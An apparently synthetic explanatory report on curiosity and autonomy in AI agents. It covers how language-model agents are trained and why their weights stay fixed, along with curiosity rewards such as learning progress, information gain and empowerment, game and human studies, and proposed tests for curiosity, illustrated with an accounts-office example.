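# Curiosity and autonomy in AI systems, and their part in learning on the job

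## How AI agents work and why their training ends before the job begins

In AI research, curiosity means choosing actions based on what the system is likely to learn from them. Autonomy means self-direction, which can include a system directing its own learning. Both ideas have a long history in robotics and machine learning. They have become more important in practice since companies began giving programming, research and office work to AI agents, because people become good at such work largely by discovering what nobody told them and remembering it. Researchers disagree on how far AI systems can do the same, and on whether a lack of curiosity or autonomy is what holds them back.

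Suppose a new employee and an AI agent join the same accounts office on the same day. The agent, for now, is a program that can read the office's files, write to its ledger and send messages. The office has habits that nobody has written down. Staff record one haulier's invoices under cost of goods instead of carriage because an auditor once asked them to. They wait for an email from the warehouse before closing the month's accounts. An account labelled "suspense 2" holds card refunds, and the person who opened it has left.

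The new employee and the agent both arrive knowing general bookkeeping. DualEntry, which sells accounting software, tested 19 general-purpose models on 101 accounting workflows, and the best reached 77.3% accuracy, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. DualEntry has a commercial interest in showing that such models fall short. By the second month, the employee has asked a colleague about the haulier, been corrected after botching a reconciliation, and learned when to stop waiting and phone the warehouse. The agent may have processed more invoices, but the numbers that make up its neural network haven't changed since the first day. From the first month, it keeps only what went into its notes, if someone arranged for it to keep any.

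The AccountingBench benchmark came fairly close to this situation. Its researchers gave language models a year of books from a real software company and compared the results with a human accountant's. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month's close, but diverged by over 15%, or about half a million dollars, later in the year. The models dated from mid-2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the figures are out of date. The drift came from errors building on earlier ones, which is not quite the same as failing to learn how a particular office works.

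### From predicting text to carrying out tasks

The core of the agent is a language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text. A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units, and each connection between units has a strength called its weight. Training adjusts these weights when the network makes mistakes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. The weights contain everything the model retains from training.

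Training begins with pretraining. At each point in a text, the network computes a probability $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far and $\theta$ is the network's weights. The training algorithm then adjusts $\theta$ slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats the process. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens to pretrain the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which has 1.6 trillion weights. To predict such varied text well, a network has to learn grammar, facts, some arithmetic and a fair amount of double-entry bookkeeping. Pretraining cannot teach it what "suspense 2" means, because no text about it exists.

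A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably carry out a job, so developers train it further, first on examples of good work and then by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. For agents, much of the reward comes from tasks that a program can check. In *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which describes a model that operates a computer using screenshots, each training task consists of an instruction, a reproducible starting state, and an executable reward function. For example, the instruction might be to export a filtered table, and the reward function would be a short script that checks for the right file afterwards.

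The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the others. In the simplest version of the calculation, if one attempt in four succeeds, the average reward is 0.25, so the successful attempt gets a credit of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The algorithm then changes the weights to make the steps of the successful attempt more probable and those of the failures less probable. In *Qwen-CUA* the script scores only the final state, so every step of an attempt gets the same credit, whether or not it helped. The last round of this training raised the model's score on held-out tasks from 0.734 to a peak of 0.770. The algorithm computed the weight changes only from the model's own reasoning and tool calls. Screenshots and the computer's responses served as context, so this stage did not directly train the model to predict how the computer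 would respond.

Developers first had success with checkable rewards mainly in mathematics and code, then extended them to tool use. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a small demonstration for Atlassian's workplace software, in which the practice environment takes a few hundred lines of Python and scores an attempt in under a second. That speed matters because training needs a great many attempts. No such script exists for a habit like the haulier's invoices, and someone would have to know about the habit before writing one.

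The reward used in training also affects how much an agent explores. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the research team at Cursor, a maker of programming tools, describes rewarding an agent for code that is correct, succinct and well engineered. The team also subtracts a penalty that grows with the agent's thinking, tool calls and turns, and grows fastest over the first few, to keep the agent quick on easy requests. The team holds that a strong programming agent has to explore a good deal. A reward for the finished solution encourages the exploration needed for that task, but it doesn't reward opening a file that would only be useful for a different task next month.

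In current practice, the stage for knowledge and the stage for action are less clearly separated. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a comparison between a rival model and its own, which had been trained on difficult reasoning but on no examples of tool use. After both received the same introductory training as agents, its own model did substantially worse on most agent benchmarks. Adding records of tool use to the pretraining data narrowed the gap substantially, and later reinforcement learning ran more stably and reached a higher level of performance.

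### The loop and the scaffold

More strictly, an agent is a language model that runs in a loop, acting through tools, reading the result and acting again. *ReAct* (2022) is an early statement of the idea. Researchers had already used language models to reason in text or to choose actions. *ReAct* interleaved the two, so a model answering a question could look something up in Wikipedia between reasoning steps. On two sets of factual tasks, this did better than a model that only produced actions and about as well as one that only reasoned. A combination of *ReAct* and pure reasoning did best.

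An agent in the accounts office might be told to reconcile the March bank statement. The model first outputs a request to open the statement. Software around the model carries out the request and adds the contents to the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. The model then produces some reasoning (a payment of £412.50 has no invoice and may be a refund) and a request to search the ledger for that amount. The software adds the result to the context, and the loop continues until the model produces a final answer. As Cursor's team describes it, the model draws each action from a set of probabilities that depend on the task, the earlier actions and their results. These probabilities are written $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_i)$, where $h_i$ is the whole history before action $a_i$ and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The history grows with every step, but the weights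 do not normally change while the agent works.

The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the loop, the tools, the prompts and any stored notes. *Scaling Managed Agents*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, separates three parts: a harness that calls the model and passes on its tool calls, a sandbox in which code runs, and a full log of the session. It also gives an example of a scaffold becoming outdated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as its context window filled, so Anthropic's engineers had the harness clear the context and restart. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this tendency, so the resets became useless. Any test of an agent therefore tests the model and the scaffold together, and a weakness in the result may come from either.

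### Why the weights stay fixed

Developers freeze a model's weights when they release it. If a user tells the model that it did well or badly, the remark enters the context window, but no training algorithm uses the remark to update the weights.

One reason training stops before release is that the same weights hold everything the model learned, so training on new material alone tends to overwrite the old, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Continued training also makes a model's behaviour harder to control. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that hostile users could train a constantly updating model into bad behaviour, and well-meaning ones could erode what it had learned before. The article also reports computer scientist Yejin Choi's worry that safety tests from before release may no longer hold for a model that keeps learning afterwards. Finally, one set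 of weights usually serves many customers, so a habit the model learned from one customer would appear in its work for all the others.

Developers can still update a model that is fixed while in use. They release new versions, and they don't have to start from scratch. Cursor's team, for example, made its agent by continuing the training of an existing model, Kimi K2.5. Transformer therefore overstates what an update requires when it says the model must be retrained on all the old material plus the new. But people decide when to update a model, which data to use and what counts as improvement. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, describe this as learning outsourced to human experts, and argue that models learn "essentially nothing" once in use. They say a child switches between watching, trying and asking as needed, whereas engineers fix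 the order of a model's lessons in advance. A new release will handle "suspense 2" no better unless somebody collects the office's records and trains the model on them.

Some experiments test exceptions to this rule. In a preprint of November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave a model with 27 billion weights graded answers to practice math problems and let it edit its own weights. The best edit raised accuracy on problems outside the practice set from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), which found no independent replication. Three smaller versions of the model made no edit or broke themselves. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate as they would need to on a job. DeepSeek lists online learning, in which a model would update as new data arrive, among the "future paradigms"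 that it hopes long context windows will help it explore.

### What a session can teach, and what ends with it

A model with fixed weights can still get better at a task during a session by using information in its context window. This is called in-context learning, and OpenAI first demonstrated it in 2020 with GPT-3. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, describe a model in use as a fixed map from context to probabilities for the next token. A different input gives a different output even though the map stays the same. Suppose a colleague writes to the agent that the haulier's invoices belong under cost of goods. From then on, that sentence is part of the input whenever the model produces an account code, which makes the right code far more probable for the haulier's next invoice.

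An agent that has seen six of the office's past entries may infer the rule without anyone stating it, which is more than looking up a stored instruction. Amayuelas and colleagues cite work that treats such inference as an implicit form of Bayesian updating, in which the examples shift probability towards the pattern that fits them. They accept that an agent's predictions can improve during a session because of what it has just observed. Dupoux and colleagues are therefore right about the weights, but their conclusion is too strong for what an agent can learn within a session.

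The context window limits how much information a model can work with at once. *DeepSeek-V4* has room for a million tokens, roughly a dozen novels, but a month of invoices, emails and ledger entries can exceed that. Performance also tends to fall well before the window is full, as the software engineer Addy Osmani notes in *Long-running Agents*. Scaffolds handle this through compaction, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the full record in the window. Anthropic's engineers warn that it is hard to know in advance which details later steps will need, and they keep the complete log outside the window so that the agent can go back to it. Cursor's team trains the model to summarise by giving its summaries the same final reward as the work that depended on them. The team reports consistently fewer errors than with summaries that the model writes on instruction alone.

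An agent loses its context when a session ends, so each new session "begins with no memory of what came before", according to an Anthropic post quoted by VentureBeat. The usual remedy is stored text. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a feature that lets an agent write files, correct them, and open them in later sessions. The agent in the accounts office could keep a note about the haulier. The note helps if the agent wrote it, if it is correct, and if the agent opens it at the right moment, but the model's weights are the same as on the first day. Other methods for retaining experience go further, and some change the weights.

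### The claim and its four questions

AI agents lack the drive to find things out and the freedom to direct their own learning, so they cannot learn a job the way human workers do.

This report examines that claim, parts of which have serious proponents. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current agents vary their actions but don't choose them based on what they would learn. Dupoux and colleagues argue that learning has to become a capability of the system itself. The mechanics described above give the claim some support, but they also suggest a rival explanation, that even a very curious agent could have nowhere to store what it found. Testing the claim means asking four separate questions.

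1. Can an agent explore? Told that the refunds do not add up, does it search, try things and ask until it finds "suspense 2"?
2. Does it explore unprompted? If it comes across the account while doing something else, does it look inside?
3. Does it choose what to learn? With a quiet afternoon, would it pick out the part of the office's work at which it is weakest and practise that?
4. Does it retain what it learned? In June, does it still have what it found out in April, and does it use it?

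An agent can be good at exploring or at remembering without being good at both. If it explores well but retains nothing, it will ask the same colleague the same good question every month. An agent with a perfect memory but no initiative will have an exact record of everything people told it, but it won't know about the account that nobody thought to mention.

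## What curiosity is and how it has been turned into a reward

Psychologists treated curiosity as a motive long before engineers tried to build it. In Daniel Berlyne's 1960 theory, it begins with something new, surprising, complex or incongruous (its parts do not fit together). Such things create a conflict between a person's expectations, which raises arousal, roughly a state of alertness. Amayuelas and colleagues summarise the theory as a search for the right level of arousal. When arousal is too high, people look for information that will settle the uncertainty, which is curiosity in this theory. A clerk who finds card refunds in "suspense 2" is in this state. When arousal is too low, people look for stimulation, like a clerk leafing through old ledgers on a slow afternoon.

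In George Loewenstein's 1994 "information gap" theory, as *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* describes it, curiosity arises when a person notices a gap between what they know and what they want to know. People therefore need some knowledge before they can be curious, because someone who has never heard of a suspense account has no gap to notice. Emily Liquin and Tania Lombrozo later found that curiosity also depends partly on a judgement that further exploration is likely to teach something, and Janet Metcalfe and colleagues have argued that people tend to feel curious when they seem to be on the verge of learning. Without some such condition, the gap theory would imply that people stay endlessly curious about questions they have no hope of answering.

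### Behaviour that resembles curiosity

An agent can try many different things without being curious. In $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, a common method in reinforcement learning, the agent takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and the best action it knows the rest of the time. It sometimes learns something useful from a random action, but it didn't choose that action for what it expected to learn. Language models also vary their output by chance. Amayuelas and colleagues contrast two agents investigating a new material. One generates a variety of hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order. The other works out which experiment would best distinguish between its hypotheses and runs that one. Both run varied experiments, but only the second chooses them for what it expects to learn.

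Novelty-seeking is closer to curiosity but differs from it. Each new page of random digits is novel, but after the first there is nothing more to learn. People respond to both novelty and learning. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and Mars let participants roam among environments that each contained a noisy but learnable sequence of events. Participants were more likely to stay where they were learning faster. When they moved on, their choice of where to go depended partly on how much they expected to learn there and partly on how novel the place was.

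An agent may also look for information because its task requires it. An agent reconciling the March bank statement searches the ledger for £412.50 because it can't finish without the answer. To test whether the agent is also curious, researchers have to remove the need for the information and see whether it still looks. A single opened file is weak evidence of curiosity, since an agent might open it for the task, for its novelty or by chance.

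### Paying a learner for its errors

Engineers usually build curiosity as an intrinsic reward, which a system computes from its own learning or surprise. They can use it alone or add it to the reward for the task:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{int}}$$

Here $r_t$ is the total reward at step $t$, $r_t^{\text{task}}$ is the reward for the assigned task, $r_t^{\text{int}}$ is the intrinsic reward, and $\beta$ is the weight on the intrinsic reward. The reinforcement-learning algorithm treats the total like any other reward, so the hard part is choosing $r_t^{\text{int}}$.

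Jürgen Schmidhuber's early proposal, from 1991, was to reward surprise. (Schmidhuber is also one of the co-authors of *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, so its history of the field comes partly from a participant.) The learner keeps a model of its environment, predicts what will happen next, and earns a reward equal to its mistake:

$$r_t^{\text{int}} = \lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is what the learner observes next, $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is what it predicted, and the double bars denote the distance between them. The reward sends the learner towards whatever it can't yet predict. As the model improves, the error and the reward shrink, which acts as a form of boredom and pushes the learner elsewhere.

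Things that nobody can predict cause the trouble. Suppose a learner in the accounts office can study three sources: the monthly rent, which it already predicts almost perfectly; the random digits in bank reference numbers; and the codes that staff give to odd invoices, which follow a rule it hasn't learned yet. It samples each source three times. The figures are invented, and each error is an average over many predictions.

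| Source | Error at samples 1, 2 and 3 | Error reward at sample 3 | Fall in error, 1 to 2 | Fall in error, 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent (already known) | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference digits (pure noise) | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Invoice codes (learnable) | 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A learner whose reward equals its error prefers the reference digits from the start, because they give a reward of 1.0 and the invoice codes give 0.8. The preference grows as the learner studies the codes, since its error on them falls while its error on the digits stays at 1.0. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after the example of an agent that finds a television showing static and never leaves it.

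### Paying for progress

Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward the fall in error. If $e_i(t)$ is the learner's recent average error on activity $i$, and $k$ is the length of time over which it compares, then its learning progress is

$$LP_i(t) = e_i(t-k) - e_i(t)$$

In the table, the rent is too easy to learn and the reference digits are impossible to learn, so both earn zero reward. The invoice codes earn 0.3 and then 0.2, so a learner rewarded for progress studies the codes. Once it has learned the rule and its error stops falling, the codes also earn zero and it can look for something else.

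One drawback of this method is that a learner can't measure progress on something it hasn't yet tried, so it must try everything at least twice or guess. Another is that a subject that is slow to learn looks exactly like noise until progress begins. If the error on a difficult reconciliation stays at 0.9 for ten attempts and then drops, a learner rewarded for progress may have left after the third. Measurements also vary by chance, so a learner that judges its progress from a few tries will see apparent progress on pure noise. Averaging over more tries fixes this but makes the learner slower to notice real progress.

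Researchers haven't settled on one formula for learning progress. *The Curious U*, a review of theories that link knowledge to the search for information, notes that several distinct algorithms could be called progress-based, and that they are proven optimal only under specific assumptions. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that the usual signed formula may be sub-optimal and that the size of the change in error should count, whatever its direction. For example, if the office adopts a new coding rule and the learner's error jumps from 0.3 to 0.9, the signed formula gives −0.6 and steers the learner away from what it needs to relearn, while the absolute version gives +0.6. A drawback of the absolute version is that random ups and downs on a noisy source no longer cancel out.

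Schmidhuber later generalised the idea to compression. A learner that finds a pattern in its past observations can store them in less space, and it is rewarded according to how quickly that record shrinks. In another system, PowerPlay, the learner also invents the problems it will make progress on.

### Information and control

Prediction error and learning progress both look backwards, at mistakes the learner has already made. Expected information gain looks forward, at how much an action should reduce the learner's uncertainty. *Decision, Inference, and Information* traces a line of research that defines curiosity as the drive to maximise it. For an action $a$,

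$$\mathrm{EIG}(a) = H(\Theta \mid D) - \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[H(\Theta \mid D, a, o)\big]$$

$\Theta$ is what the learner is learning about, $D$ is everything it has observed so far, and $o$ is the result of the action. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty computed as $-\sum p \log p$ over the probabilities $p$ of the possible answers. $\mathbb{E}_o$ is the average over possible results, weighted by the probability the learner assigns to each.

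Suppose the learner gives even odds to "suspense 2" holding card refunds or payroll corrections, which is one bit of uncertainty. Opening the account gains the full bit. Asking a colleague who is right 80% of the time leaves the odds at 80 to 20, or 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so asking gains 0.28 bits. Tossing a coin gains nothing because the result is unrelated to the account, even though the learner can't predict it. A learner rewarded for information gain therefore avoids the noisy TV from the start, provided it recognizes the noise as noise. Computing information gain exactly requires a probability for every hypothesis and every possible result. This is easy with two hypotheses but infeasible for a whole office, so practical systems approximate it.

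Empowerment rewards control. It measures how much an agent's choice of action determines what happens next:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(S'; A \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $A$ the action, $S'$ the next state, and $I$ the mutual information between $A$ and $S'$, which is the number of bits the action reveals about the outcome. The maximum is over all probability distributions $p(a)$ on the available actions. An agent with four buttons that reliably lead to four different states has an empowerment of two bits. If all four buttons do the same thing, or if the outcome is random regardless of the button, its empowerment is zero. Empowerment differs from curiosity proper because an agent could have full control of a situation it already understands. But an agent usually has to find out what its actions do before it can use them, so rewarding control also leads to a good deal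 of learning. Human experimenters seem to care about control too. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that children and adults are sensitive to controllability when they choose how to intervene in a causal system.

### What curiosity rewards achieved in games

Video games became the main testing ground because many give no points until the player has taken a long series of correct actions. An agent that acts at random may never earn the first point, and would then have nothing to learn from.

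*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) rewards an agent for errors in predicting the next screen's features, a short list of numbers that summarizes the screen. If the agent had to predict every pixel instead, it would be rewarded for staring at moving leaves, which are hard to predict. One network is trained to identify the agent's action from the features of the screens before and after it, so the features tend to keep what bears on the agent's actions and drop the leaves. A second network predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and its error is the reward. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent with this reward and no points from the game learned to get through over 30% of the first level.

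A year later, in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including a large set of Atari games. Many of the agents scored well without ever receiving the score, and the *Mario* agent, trained with far more computing power, reached 11 levels. This is partly because of how people design games. A player who dies goes back to the beginning, which is too familiar to give a curious agent much reward, so the agent learns to stay alive. Progress in such games also mostly means reaching new screens. An agent rewarded for surprise will do well wherever the designer has put the surprises on the path to winning, but office work is rarely set up that way.

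The same study tested the noisy TV, until then a thought experiment, by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed dramatically. The learned features didn't help, because the agent itself caused the noise. Burda and another group of colleagues then tried a different error signal, random network distillation, in which the agent predicts the output of a second network with fixed random weights. That network always produces the same output for the same screen. The agent's error is small for familiar screens and large for new ones, so the method measures novelty more than understanding. It beat the average human score at *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game notorious for its sparse rewards.

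Researchers still use surprise as a reward. Herald Business' *Curiosity made robots learn like children* reports a study from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology in which simulated robots learned to carry out spoken-style commands. After 60,000 rounds of training, robots with only the task reward succeeded 41% of the time, and robots with additional rewards succeeded 85.1% of the time. Midway through training, the second group neglected its tasks and wandered about, and its success rate suffered before it overtook the first. The additional rewards were for both surprise and moving in new ways, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of curiosity from that of more varied movement. The robots also didn't all benefit reliably. In a harder version, where they had to do the opposite of some commands, individual success rates ranged from 5% to 90%.

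Francesco Poli's group at Cambridge has tested a form of curiosity based on learning progress instead of surprise. According to Infobae's *La curiosidad puede contribuir a organizar la complejidad cerebral* (2026), the group trained small neural networks on 20 tasks. The curious networks switched task when their learning slowed below a threshold, and the others switched at random. All of them mastered the 20 tasks, but the curious networks did better on tasks they had never seen. The comparison is useful because both kinds of network practised the same tasks and differed in when they switched. However, the networks' weights changed throughout, which doesn't normally happen in a deployed language model.

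### Whether people follow learning progress

The Cambridge group took its switching rule from infants. It analysed eye-tracking records of 275 infants, aged 8 to 15 months, who watched coloured shapes appear in places that followed a learnable pattern. The infants tended to look away when their rate of learning fell below their own average.

With adults, researchers can measure progress more directly. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, analysed data from 382 people who played an online guessing game. Each turn, a player saw a cartoon monster from one of four families, guessed which of two foods it liked, and learned the answer. In the easiest family, one visible feature varied and determined the food. The next family added an irrelevant feature, and the third required the player to combine two features. In the fourth,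 the computer assigned the foods at random. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players had 250 turns in which they chose the family themselves. The researchers told about half of them to learn as much as possible for a test at the end, and gave the others no goal.

The players with no goal still learned. Of these 186 players, 120 mastered at least two of the three learnable families and 52 mastered all three. Of the 196 who expected a test, 146 mastered at least two and 88 mastered all three. (The paper's text gives 29.59% and 36.56% for mastery of all three, but by its own counts those are the shares who mastered exactly two, with the groups swapped.) Expecting a test also drew players to the random family, where they spent 36.9% of their turns, compared with 23.4% for players with no goal and the 25% expected by chance. The random family had the lowest success rate, so a learner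 who works hardest on their weakest subject will end up practising something that can't be learned, as in the noisy-TV problem.

To find out what guided these choices, Ten and colleagues gave each family $i$ a value at each turn $t$:

$$U_{i,t} = w_{PC}\, PC_{i,t} + w_{LP}\, LP_{i,t}$$

$PC$ is the player's proportion of correct guesses over the last 15 turns with that family, and $LP$ is the change in that proportion between the earlier and later parts of those turns. The weights $w_{PC}$ and $w_{LP}$ describe how much each quantity attracts a player. The researchers looked for the weights that best reproduced each player's choices. The model with both terms fitted best for 71% of the players who expected a test and 74% of the others, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. Players who mainly followed learning progress mastered all three families 64% of the time, compared with 35%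 for players who mainly sought low success rates. The first group also spent less time on the random family.

That is good evidence that changes in performance influence what people choose to practise, but weaker evidence that people are drawn to progress in general. On a normalised scale, the average weight on learning progress was only 0.079 for players without a goal and 0.062 for the rest, with standard deviations above 0.6, so a large minority must have leaned away from families on which their performance was changing. Players who followed progress did get better results, but this is only a correlation, since nobody assigned players to a strategy. The measure is also rough, because if a player guesses at random on the fourth family, the two halves of a 15-turn window will differ by about 20 percentage points on average by luck.

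### Children, adults and agents in the same game

Choosing among four families of monsters is much more limited than open-ended exploration. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) used Crafter, a simple relative of Minecraft in which a player gathers wood and stone, makes tools, finds food and fights off monsters. Some achievements depend on others, so a pickaxe needs a crafting table, which needs wood. The researchers analysed the play of 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 or over. Players watched a short video about the buttons and then had up to 20 minutes to play, with no objective and no visible score.

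The researchers compared them with three agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning and a fourth that acted at random. NovelD received a reward for moving from familiar states to new ones, and APT for visiting a wide spread of states. The third agent received points for the game's achievements and for staying healthy. The team trained 13 copies of each learning agent for a million steps.

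Adults beat both curiosity-driven agents on every measure of exploration. The agent rewarded for achievements usually beat the curiosity-driven agents too, and matched adults on the average number of achievements per game, the measure closest to its own reward. All the agents took over 100 times as many interactions as people to reach similar performance. APT did worse than the other trained agents even on the spread of states it visited, which it was supposed to maximise, so part of its weakness lay in how the algorithm pursued its objective. The gap between people and agents also reflects prior knowledge as well as curiosity. Of the children, 92% had played video games and 77% had played Minecraft, and even a person who has never played either knows that axes are used to cut down trees.

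The team then asked which objective best tracked how far people got. It computed each player's empowerment with the formula given earlier, and entropy from how evenly a player's time was spread over different states. For information gain it used a simpler count, in which trying an action in a given state $N$ times is worth $\log(1+N)$ in total. The first try earns 0.69, the second 0.41 and the tenth about 0.10. In the preprint, entropy and empowerment both had significant positive correlations with people's achievement scores, and information gain did not. Lidayan and colleagues suggest this is because a player can earn a lot of information gain by pressing every button everywhere, though most presses do nothing. The measure counts unfamiliar actions, which makes it closer to novelty than to the reduction in uncertainty in the formal definition. We can therefore conclude little from this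 result about information gain as formally defined.

The result changed in the published version. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) reports that all three objectives correlated positively with progress in both children and adults. In children, entropy and empowerment still had the stronger correlations. The study had about 50 players, too few to rely on the ranking of the three objectives. The objectives also overlap with the scores, because the researchers' description of a state includes what the player is carrying. A player who makes a pickaxe enters states that a player without one can't reach, so achievement raises entropy whether or not the player was seeking variety.

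In people and agents, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues infer that a reward for entropy, or variety, could guide early exploration, and a reward for empowerment, or control, could take over once most things are no longer new. They haven't yet trained an agent that way.

They also transcribed what players said to themselves. Among the 10 children who talked enough to analyse, those who devoted more of their remarks to goals ("I need to mine some stuff") got further, with a correlation of 0.8. The proportion of remarks that were questions was unrelated to progress. The analysis was exploratory and the sample was very small, and a child who is already doing well may have more goals to talk about.

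## What curiosity would require of a language-model agent

The curious agents that learned to play *Mario* changed their weights as they played, but a language-model agent works with fixed weights, so researchers have to decide what would count as curiosity for it. Amayuelas and colleagues propose five requirements and argue that current agents don't meet them. They say these agents explore "stochastically", because their actions vary by chance or with the context rather than with what the agent would learn from them.

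This position rests on a distinction between two kinds of change, and Amayuelas and colleagues hold that curiosity needs both. In what they call interaction-level exploration, an agent varies its actions and gathers new context. In model-level adaptation, the part of the system that predicts the environment becomes more accurate. An agent that opens forty files in the accounts office has explored, but it may be no better at predicting what the forty-first contains.

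The requirements apply to the whole system, so the predictions don't have to come from the language model's weights. They could come from a list of written hypotheses or a second neural network. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes the second option, with the language model reasoning and choosing actions while a separate model estimates the present and future state of the environment.

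### The requirements and their tests

A curious agent has to predict how its environment will respond to its actions. Some training methods that researchers have called curiosity-driven don't require this, because they reward a model for producing text to which it assigns low probability. A model could earn that reward by writing an unusual sentence about the "suspense 2" account without opening the account. To test whether an agent makes accurate predictions, researchers would have it state the outcome it expects before each action, then score that prediction against what happened.

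The agent also has to update from interaction, meaning that its predictions improve during the work because of what it observes there. The proposed test measures the agent's error on outcomes it hasn't seen, before and after a controlled set of observations, and compares the drop with that of a second agent that didn't get the observations. The second agent is needed because a language model can already predict many outcomes from its training. If an agent codes the haulier's seventh invoice correctly, it may have learned from the first six or guessed from general bookkeeping, and testing a copy that never saw those six would show which.

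Next, the agent has to act in order to learn, choosing actions that it expects to improve its predictions. To test this, researchers give the agent several actions that are about equally useful for the task and check whether it prefers the most informative one. They then switch off the signal that rewards learning, and the preference should disappear. Amayuelas and colleagues propose their tests for systems whose inner workings nobody can inspect, but this one is hard to complete on such a system. An ordinary language-model agent has no separate learning signal to switch off.

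Researchers can't rely on what the agent says about its reasons either. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compared how strongly reasoning models expressed an intention to explore with how novel their chosen actions were. Two of the three measures of exploration had no correlation with the stated intention, and the third had a weak one. With a tool that estimated uncertainty, all three correlations became positive. The results show that a stated intention to explore is poor evidence of exploration. The measures track novelty more closely than information, so they can't establish whether the models chose informative experiments.

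Retention, the fourth requirement, means that the improvement lasts beyond the context window in which it arose. To test this, researchers would clear the agent's context, leave its notes or other stored state in place, and measure the accuracy of its predictions again. They would then erase the stored state too and test them again. If the predictions remain accurate after the first step but not the second, the stored state contained what the agent had learned.

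An agent that meets these four requirements has the form of curiosity that Amayuelas and colleagues call task-driven, even if a person told it what to study. For open-ended curiosity, it must also choose what to investigate, for instance by proposing its own problem or measure of success. Amayuelas and colleagues suggest no behavioural test for this.

### A worked example

Suppose a program crashes while preparing invoices, and an agent has two equally likely explanations. Either two processes are writing to the same file at once, or one customer's record is corrupt. Test A runs the program again unchanged, and it will crash under both explanations. Test B runs the processes one at a time. The program then succeeds with probability 0.9 if the simultaneous writes caused the crash and 0.1 if the corrupt record did.

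The agent starts with one bit of uncertainty. Test A leaves it with one bit, so the gain is zero. Test B succeeds with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. After a success, the timing explanation has probability 0.9, and after a crash it has probability 0.1. Either way the remaining uncertainty is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

so test B gains about 0.53 bits.

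A curious agent makes this comparison, at least roughly, and runs test B. If the program succeeds, the agent raises its confidence in the timing explanation to 0.9. Repeating test B would then provide only about 0.21 bits of information, so opening the customer's record might be more useful. The agent uses the new probabilities to make that choice and keeps them for the next crash.

A merely varied agent may come up with the same explanations and tests, but picks between the tests arbitrarily. Half the time it runs test A and learns nothing, so it gains 0.27 bits on average from its first test. It may still find the fault, since each result enters its context and affects what it does next. It may also run test B first by luck, so researchers would need to watch it work on many faults before they could tell the two agents apart.

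Even a consistent preference for test B wouldn't prove curiosity, since fixing the program requires that test anyway. The proposed test therefore requires actions that are about equally useful for the task. For example, researchers could check whether the agent still looks for the cause of the problem when the user is already happy with a workaround.

### Systems that people have called curious or open-ended

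Amayuelas and colleagues apply their requirements to systems whose designs are public. One is Reflexion, in which an agent that fails at a task writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before the next attempt. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) tested the design on 134 household tasks in a text game. With the notes, an agent built on GPT-3 completed 130 of them over 12 rounds of attempts, while the same agent without notes stopped improving after six or seven rounds. The notes helped, but they were advice about how to succeed. No part of Reflexion scores predictions about the environment, so the agent can't choose actions to improve those predictions. Its memory also holds only one to three notes. Developers still use the design, and *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a version that keeps three.

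*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is a harder case. In it, GPT-4 played Minecraft with the goal of "discovering as many diverse things as possible". The model proposed its own tasks, wrote programs to carry them out, and stored the ones that worked in a library. In 160 rounds it found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the agents it was compared with. The researchers then put it in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, three times each. It completed all twelve attempts. Without the library it completed eleven and took longer, so the stored skills carried over.

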